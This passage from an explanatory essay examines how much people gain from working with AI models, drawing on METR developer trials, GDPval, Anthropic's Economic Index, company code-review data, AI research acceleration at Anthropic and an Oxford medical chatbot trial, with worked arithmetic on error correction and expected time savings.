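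Splitting a task helps mainly because it makes checking easier. The model in the earlier example, with a one-hour time horizon, succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. If a user splits a four-hour task into four one-hour parts and checks none of them, all four are right only 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If she can recognise a good result and allows up to three independent attempts at each part, each part succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole task 59% of the time. Three attempts at the undivided task would take the model at least as much work and succeed only 32% of the time.

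The outside contractors in METR's experiment with its own software lacked context, and someone who knows the code can pass on some of it in a sentence. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the user supplies less context. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and its prompts normally explain the job in detail. The researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. Human experts rated GPT-5's work lower with the short prompts, and the model struggled to work out the missing context.

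Finishing a model's work can take a person much less time than doing all of it. METR's staff thought a person could make the model's code mergeable in 26 minutes on average, and a nearly finished result is quite valuable to someone willing to spend that time.

### Ten steps and one error

The effect of catching errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a job has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and a person catches and repairs a share c of the errors. The chance that the whole job comes out right is

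P = [1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)]ⁿ

With ten steps and q = 0.9:

| Errors the person repairs | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all ten do | Number of steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | about 7 |
| Half | 95% | 60% | about 14 |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | about 69 |

A fairly careless supervisor nearly doubles the model's success rate, and a very good one lets the model complete jobs about ten times longer. The same model could therefore look weak when tested alone but strong when supervised by someone who knows the subject.

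The calculation assumes that every step has to be right, that errors are independent, and that the person's repairs are complete and made before the error affects anything else. It also assumes that she never spoils a correct step. If she repairs half the errors but spoils 2% of the correct steps, the success rate drops from 60% to 49%.

Errors also tend to cluster. For example, a model that misreads the request at the start may take ten wrong steps as a result. A person who reads the model's plan before it begins can prevent all of these errors with one remark, which takes much less time than finding and repairing them one by one at the end.

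Attention is the main cost. On average only one of the ten steps is wrong, but the person has to look at all ten to find it. If a check takes 5 minutes and a repair 20, catching nine errors in ten costs her

10 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 68 minutes

That is worthwhile if she would need five hours to do the job herself, but not if she would need 75 minutes. The arrangement works best when checking is much faster than doing. If a better model got 99% of the steps right, she would have to read about a hundred steps to find each error, and few people read the hundredth step as carefully as the first.

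### Two hours, 3.5 hours or 19 hours

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports based on records of how people use Claude. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), used these records to estimate something like a time horizon for people using Claude in their own work.

The study used two random samples from the week of November 13 to 20, 2025. One had a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and the other had a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. A chat conversation can include many exchanges, but each API record contains only one request and one response, because nothing in the data links it to earlier exchanges. Most of the usage involved Claude Sonnet 4.5.

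Claude itself judged from each transcript whether it had completed the task, and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI. To check these judgments for the chat service, Appel and colleagues compared them with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations in which users had sent feedback. For the API, they used a mix of internal and artificial examples. Claude's answers matched the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a more elaborate one. Anthropic had found in earlier work that Claude's time estimates correlated with the time people spent on software tasks. Appel and colleagues describe their measures as directionally accurate and warn against treating them as exact.

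They then grouped the transcripts by type of task, using a US government catalogue of occupational tasks, and plotted each type's success rate against the estimated time a human would need. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the data crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chat data, success fell much more slowly, and the line crossed 50% at about 19 hours. METR's solo horizon for the same model was about 2 hours.

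Anthropic offers two explanations in its summary of the report. Chat users can break a complex task into smaller steps and correct the model as they go. They also choose which tasks to bring, and probably pick ones they expect the model to do well.

Feedback very likely accounts for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. By the simple correction arithmetic, users would have to repair about 82% of the errors to stretch a horizon from 3.5 to 19 hours. Claude estimated that the average chat task would take a professional 3.1 hours alone and took the user about 15 minutes with Claude. Some people may repair that many errors at that pace, but it would be surprising if typical users did.

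Users can raise a model's observed success rate without giving it any feedback, by choosing which tasks to hand over. Suppose Claude can do half of all ten-hour tasks, and users recognise three-quarters of the ones it can't do and keep those for themselves. Out of 100 tasks, they hand over the 50 that will work and 12 or 13 that won't, so the observed success rate is 80% instead of 50%. The 80% overstates how often Claude could do a randomly chosen ten-hour task, but it is the correct figure for the tasks users hand over, and choosing suitable tasks is one of the ways a person adds to a model's work. The figure excludes the other 37 or 38 tasks, which users still have to do themselves.

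The gap between the two Anthropic figures also reflects differences in the records and the tasks. Some API records come from the middle of a longer session, so Claude, which judges each record alone, may count a sensible intermediate step as a failure. Software and mathematics make up 52% of API use and 36% of chat use. Chat transcripts also contain more evidence about the outcome, though a user who gives up and leaves without complaint may look satisfied.

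The 19-hour figure has another weakness, because Appel and colleagues got it by extending the line beyond most of the data. As a rough illustration, suppose the line passes through the chat average, a 67% success rate at 3.1 hours. To reach 50% at 19 hours, it must fall by only about 1.1 percentage points per hour. With a line this shallow, small errors greatly change where it reaches 50%. If Claude overestimates its success rate by five points, the line reaches 50% at about 14 hours instead of 19. If the true decline is 0.7 points per hour, it reaches 50% at about 27 hours. METR's caution about its own measurements above 16 hours is appropriate here too.

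Even the 3.5-hour figure is less reliable than it looks. Claude judged only 49% of all API records successful, although their estimated length averaged 1.7 hours, and the fitted line is well above 50% at that length. The line is based on averages for each type of task, so a few very common types with low success rates, such as debugging, could lower the overall success rate without moving the line much.

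So the data suggest that people get more out of Claude in conversation than its solo horizon would imply, but "19 hours" shouldn't be quoted as the length of job a person and Claude can do together. Repeating the exercise also wouldn't reliably show whether models are improving because, as Appel and colleagues point out, users may give a better model harder tasks, which would keep the success rate the same.

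### Do people get better at it?

If users contribute a lot, they should get better results with practice. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) uses February data to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again by Claude's own assessment.

Experienced users might simply bring easier tasks. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow type of task, such as financial modelling for a particular company, the difference fell to about 3 points. When it also allowed for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country, among other things, the difference was about 4 points. Experienced users were more likely to work through several versions with Claude and less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction.

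This is consistent with learning by doing, but people who tried Claude, got poor results and left don't appear among the experienced users. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, which its statistical controls can't remove. It would have to follow the same people over time, including those who stop using Claude, to separate the effects of practice from those of selection.

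A difference of 4 points is also modest. If newer users succeed in 65 of 100 conversations, experienced users succeed in 69. This suggests that six months' practice with the software makes less difference than one might expect from the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours. Knowledge of the subject may matter more, but the comparison doesn't measure it. The small difference also doesn't mean that people contribute little, since newer users choose tasks and correct mistakes too.

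The latest edition of Anthropic's Index, updated on June 26, 2026, doesn't provide a new horizon, but it does describe how differently people can approach the same job (Anthropic, 2026). The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, while the median session in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, had a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose Anthropic's most capable models, but they also delegate more when the model is the same.

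Thirteen rounds may produce a better article than one round would, or the first twelve drafts may have been bad. Another of the June findings is ambiguous in the same way. Users took 1.53 times as many turns on work associated with the best-paid third of occupations as on work associated with the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more per turn. People evidently stay involved when the work is valuable, but harder work would need more corrections anyway, so we can't tell from the number of turns how much the corrections helped.

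### Comparing a model with a professional

GDPval compares a model directly with a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The researchers published 220 tasks and used those for the main comparison.

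For each of these tasks, an expert in the same occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabeled finished products. At least one is by a professional, and the rest are by models. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the main results, the researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts judge each result, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

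The experts could sometimes tell which model had produced the work, because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and all graders were equally accurate, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, since

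0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71

Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, since one lawyer may prefer a short memo and another a thorough one. Random disagreement pulls the result towards 50%, which makes a weak model look better than it is and a strong one look worse.

In the original 2025 results, the experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest rate of any model tested. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, it reported rates of 84.9% for that model, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI built the benchmark and makes two of these models, so independent results would be useful.

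Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version, GDPval-AA v2, which rates models on an Elo scale. Its ratings can't be converted into OpenAI's percentages. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which under the standard Elo formula means losing about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra used 24 turns per task, Sol used 45, and Claude Opus 5 used 60. If Astra lost because it stopped too soon, a user could sometimes fix this by telling it to check its work and continue.

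GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% on GDPval doesn't mean that it can do 85% of a professional's job, because the tasks are self-contained, need no conversation with colleagues or clients, and come with the context in the prompt. On GDPx, where agents have to find the context themselves, the best score was 12%. GDPval is closer to a situation where the user has already chosen the task and explained it well, and the marking covers only what the model does after that.

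### How much time would the expert save?

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a professional tried the model first. She gives it the task, reviews the result, and does the whole job herself if the result isn't good enough. Her expected time is

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time she needs to review the result, w is the model's win rate against a professional, and H is the time she would need to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. The researchers based H on the professionals' own reports, which other experts checked, and measured R by timing graders the first time they marked each task.

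For GPT-5, w was 39% and M was about 4.5 minutes, so

E[T] = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

She saves 44 minutes, so she works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. She would be 90 times as fast (404 / 4.5) only if the model never failed and its work needed no review.

The formula also shows when trying the model is worthwhile. She saves time only if M + R is less than wH, so the win rate must exceed

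113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

A model can therefore lose most of its comparisons with professionals and still be worth trying. A weaker one wastes her time:

| Win rate | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5, counting ties) | 175 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% (a model that always wins) | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

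Patwardhan and colleagues report the first two speeds. The last two rows use their formula with higher win rates, GPT-5's working time and the same review time. Once a model rarely fails, nearly all the remaining time goes to review, so a better model can't save much more unless the expert trusts it enough to check less.

She can also ask the model to try again before doing the work herself. With up to n attempts, the expected time is

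E[Tₙ] = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ H

As n grows, this approaches (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone. For GPT-4o it is about 880 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the job without AI, because she reviews many failed attempts and spends nearly two hours on each.

Some of the assumptions make the model look less useful than it is. A professional who gets a flawed draft would often repair it instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's work. The experts rated about 29% of these bad or catastrophic and preferred the model's version in 23% of cases. Their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but the professional's was better. If half of GPT-5's failures needed only an hour's repair, the expected time in the example would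 fall from 360 to 255 minutes. The researchers also note that a second attempt should have a better chance than the first, because the expert can explain what went wrong.

Other assumptions make the model look more useful. The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the request and gather the files. With GPT-5, 44 minutes of preparation would cancel the whole saving. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure, which is doubtful when experts agree with each other only 71% of the time. About 3% of GPT-5's losing results were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If the reviewer missed one of those, the harm could far outweigh the time saved on all the other tasks.

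Models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often on longer ones, so a calculation from averages misses that failures are disproportionately on the work that takes longest to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours, with a win rate of 50%, and half take 11.5 hours, with a win rate of 28%. The average length and win rate are almost the same as before, but the expected time rises to about 392 minutes and the saving shrinks from 44 minutes to 13. Choosing which tasks to give the model could recover some of the lost saving.

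No expert in the study did the work with a model's help. The formula predicts the gain from measured reviewing times and win rates, and the predicted gain for GPT-5 is small enough that a modest error in either could turn it into a loss. Researchers have since timed people in randomised trials, mostly with software developers, and the next section covers those results.

### A port of half a million lines

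The most impressive examples of people working with AI come from individual projects. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported using AI to port Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. The port involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read them all, the engineer would have had to read more than one line per second for ten hours a day. So the engineer must have supervised largely by deciding how to divide the work, setting up automatic checks and looking into the failures they found, rather than by carefully checking every step as in the ten-step example.

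A port is unusually well suited to this because the old program already shows how the new one should behave. The same was true in Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where agents rebuilt much smaller programs without supervision. Sumner also knew the original code as well as anyone.

The case shows that a project of this size is possible for at least one expert with suitable tools. It provides one value of J, the joint result, but not H, what the person would have done alone, or M, what the agents would have done alone. Those missing values matter less than usual for estimating uplift because the effect is so large. Even if an engineer could port 1,000 lines a day by hand, the job would take 535 working days, or more than two years. The 1,000-line figure is debatable, but no plausible rate would bring the time down to 11 days.

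A bigger problem is that we don't have M, the agents' result without Sumner, and can't infer it from the completed port. The agents might have got stuck in the first week without him, in which case a solo score would badly understate what they could help to achieve. Or they might have finished the port with a page of instructions and no supervision, in which case most of the credit belongs to them and a long enough solo test would have shown it.

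It also can't show how often such projects succeed. An engineer whose port fails after 11 days has less reason to write about it, and Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025 and benefits from the publicity. The number of lines is a poor measure of quality, as the C compiler with its broken "Hello world" showed. An assessment of the port should count the bugs that users find later and the hours people spend fixing them, along with the original 11 days.

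## Do experienced workers get as much from AI as its scores suggest?

Jarred Sumner ported Bun once, with AI, so nobody knows how long he would have needed without it. A randomised trial can show how long tasks take on average without AI, by randomly choosing which ones people do with it. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI.

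### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

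On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work to their projects, where another developer usually reviewed it. They also reported how long they had spent, including time on any changes the reviewer asked for.

Many studies count lines of code or pull requests, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or a developer splits the same work into smaller pieces. In this trial, the tasks were listed before the coin flip, so the work was already fixed and AI could mainly change how long it took.

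Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers could misjudge hours they had recorded themselves because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. With about 15 tasks per person, some much longer than others, a difference of 19% is easy to miss.

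The result surprised people, partly because AI had done well on coding benchmarks and earlier experiments had found that it made programmers 21% to 56% faster. The 56% figure came from an experiment in which developers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass a set of visible tests, a task as clearly defined as most benchmark tasks.

METR's other results from that period make the slowdown less puzzling. Its staff found that none of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet code they reviewed was ready to merge, even when it passed the tests. Maintainers also worked far faster than the newcomers whose times are the basis for a model's time horizon. If the AI's attempt at a two-hour task was useless, 23 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking would be enough to produce the average slowdown.

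Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using 143 hours of labelled screen recordings among other evidence. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. Many of the five were specific to this setting, and they warned that later models might well speed up the same developers. The 19% slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

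### The second trial

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had started in August 2025. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. It paid developers $50 an hour, less than the first trial did.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
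| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Cutting the time by 18% lets a developer do about 22% more work in the same hours. But both intervals from the second trial include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable for other reasons.

The most serious problem is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

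Withholding even a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose they make up a fifth of a developer's work, measured by the time it would take by hand, and AI saves 90% of the time on them and 4% on everything else. The overall saving is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 4% ≈ 21%

but if she withholds them, the trial records only 4%.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, or worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and then found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If they counted the waiting time, AI looked slower than it was. The problems mostly bias the result in the same direction:

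| Problem | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users decline to take part | too small |
| Developers withhold tasks that suit AI | too small |
| Developers work on other things while an agent runs | too small if they count the waiting time |
| Developers abandon tasks they must do without AI | too small if those were the long ones |
| The finished work differs in quality | could go either way |

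METR therefore thinks the measured savings are probably a lower bound. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the study, which limits the bias, but the missing developers include the most active AI users.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD got a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This is a useful rough check, but the missing tasks may not resemble anything in the data. For example, they could include tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, which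 is a far larger saving than 25%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but developers' refusal to work without AI for $50 an hour is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Those developers must believe that AI helps them, but the developers in the first trial believed the same even though AI slowed them down.

### Time saved and value added

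METR has since tried cheaper methods than trials. One study (METR, 2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work without AI, and METR divided this by the time the staff spent. The ratios for individual staff members ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio kept more than two main agents running on average, while the others mostly ran one. The trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

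METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The judge usually estimated longer times than people did, and the transcripts leave out meetings and other work done without AI. People also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose someone uses AI to build a dashboard in 20 minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. The ratio is 15, but if she would never have built it by hand, she hasn't saved five hours. In one check of eight pull requests, work that the staff member would have skipped without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. Epoch AI likewise says of its own estimates that engineers without AI "would build less, or build differently."

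METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to separate gains in speed from gains in value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

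Respondents also estimated that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down participants in the first trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be correct. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

For experienced programmers in early 2026, this evidence fits anything from a gain of a few percent to a doubling. The low end comes from a trial that lost many of the cases most likely to show a gain, and the high end from people's own estimates, which have been badly wrong before.

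### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company didn't limit how much engineers could use its AI tools, so the researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

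The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept rising with use. He and his colleagues measured this by comparing developers with their own earlier output, relative to other developers whose AI use hadn't changed that month. Under the strictest controls for the calendar month, output reached 1.5 times its earlier level at the observed amount of use, and doubling took about nine months of use.

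Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests, and the additional ones were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting up their work. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. Comparing each developer's work before and after adopting AI removes lasting differences between people, but a developer who starts using AI just before a busy project will still appear to benefit from AI.

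Senior engineers gained about as much as junior ones. The age of the code mattered more, with larger gains in repositories created since 2022 and barely any in old ones. An earlier study, Daniotti (2025), estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised programmers' output by 3.6%, with nearly all the gains going to experienced programmers. So the slowdown in METR's first trial may have had more to do with large, old projects than with the developers' skill.

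The downside showed up in code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automatic reviewers soon reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later undid or repaired merged changes stayed flat. That is reassuring, but the rate reflects only faults that somebody notices, and people who approve code without comment may notice fewer.

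### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is still some way from a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, through three generations of tools. The first completed lines as the developer typed, the second were agents that worked alongside the developer, and the third were agents that worked unsupervised until they finished a task. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. After adopting all three kinds of tool, the average developer's activity was higher at every stage, but by very different amounts:

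| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review code, combine it with other people's work and decide what to release, and faster coding doesn't speed that up much. In their production model, let A be the code coming from the AI-assisted stage and K the human effort at the next stage. With equal weights, for simplicity, output is

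Y = (½Aʳ + ½Kʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, so r is −3. If A and K both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Any further increase requires more human effort. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output.

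Bottlenecks may not explain the whole drop. AI tends to write longer code, and an agent may save its changes more often than a person does, so the figures at the top of the table could exaggerate how much useful code people gained. Becker and colleagues had raised this objection to earlier studies that counted commits (saved changes). The number of releases is harder to inflate by accident, but the number of fixes in a release varies widely.

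Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share didn't find even a modest audience. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't show which. Total use is also a harsh test of productivity, because people have limited time for apps, however good they are. And the figures leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit may be.

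### How much faster is Anthropic?

Anthropic has unusually good access to AI and strong reasons to use it well. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much faster the company works. Claude's share would be 80% if engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times that amount, but also if Claude wrote four-fifths of what engineers would otherwise have written and the total stayed the same.

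Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that comes closer to measuring output. The company meets it when it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and automated research plausibly explains the change (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In September it again found no sustained doubling due to AI, although it estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These findings were also self-reported. They are compatible with the 80% figure because writing code is only part of AI research.

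METR examined data inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October, and in November it published a higher estimate. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI raised it from about 1.2 times the old pace to 2 times.

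The estimate depends heavily on the method. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also relies on an index of benchmark scores, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that this index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If benchmark scores increasingly overstate what models can do, the estimated acceleration is too high as well.

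Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal as a way to avoid helping competitors go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

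Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. The two figures could still both be roughly right. If AI makes half of the company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole speeds up by

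1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85 times

Anthropic has since changed its position. In a stock-market filing of November 10, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

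### Bad scores, bottlenecks or lack of practice?

A model can score well and still add little to output because the score was too high, because other steps slow the work down, or because people haven't yet learned to use the tool. Better tests would correct the score, more reviewers would help if review is the slow step, and training would help only if people lack practice.

If the score was too high, we would expect clients and maintainers to often reject the model's work when they don't know who made it, and developers to spend much of their time repairing it. This fits METR's first trial fairly well, since code from that generation of models needed a lot of repair.

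With a bottleneck, the work is good enough but has to wait, so finished code should pile up in front of reviewers, and giving them more time should increase releases even if the model stays the same. The doubled review load that He and colleagues found suggests such a bottleneck. The company still reached its target, apparently because machines took over much of the reviewing and people read less closely. A company can remove a bottleneck by lowering its standards, and no one could tell from a count of merged pull requests.

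If lack of practice limits what people get from AI, they should get more from the same model as they use it more. Output at that company grew with use, and only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before. But three major new models appeared during the company study, and the company's records don't show which model each developer was using. Comparing colleagues within the same month helps separate the effect of practice from that of newer models, although experienced users may have switched to better models sooner.

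An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every team the same model for six months and randomly assigning teams to get training, extra reviewing time, both or neither. The researchers would count the changes that customers still used at the end, and independent experts would judge a sample of the model's unedited work without knowing where it came from. If neither training nor extra reviewing time helped and the experts rejected most of the sample, the score was probably too high. The experiment needs teams that get both because training might only produce more code for the same overworked reviewers, in which case it would help only the teams with extra reviewing time.

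## Can a person and a model together do worse than the model alone?

In a large British trial, people who asked chatbots about medical problems such as a sudden headache did much worse than the same models had done alone. People in that position usually lack two advantages that programmers have when they work with AI. Programmers know their subject, and when a program crashes they can see at once that something is wrong.

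In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, each about someone who falls ill at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

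| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, so the models provided no uplift. On naming conditions, people with a chatbot scored about 60 points below the models alone, which is negative synergy. A hospital that saw only the models' own score of 94.9% would have greatly overestimated how much the models would help patients.

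In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, so accuracy had already fallen by more than 20 percentage points before users had a suggestion to accept or reject. When tested alone, the models had read the whole scenario, but users often passed on only part of it. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message left out information the model needed. Wording also mattered. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

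The score fell by more than 30 further points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. A typical conversation mentioned about two possible conditions, and the participant had to choose between them with little information, though only about a third of the suggestions were right.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted how people did. A developer who tested a medical chatbot this way would have missed most of the problem.

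The participants were acting out a story, and people in real pain might describe it more or less fully. The models date from 2024. But experiments with other tasks and newer models have also found both failures, in which facts never reach the model or the user handles its advice badly.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured what happens when a model gets its instructions in pieces. They took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, including programming, database queries and school arithmetic, and split each into separate facts. In one puzzle, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Normally the model gets all of this at once. In the split version, it is first told only that someone wants to know when Jay will be ready, and a simulated user then reveals at most one more fact per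 turn. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

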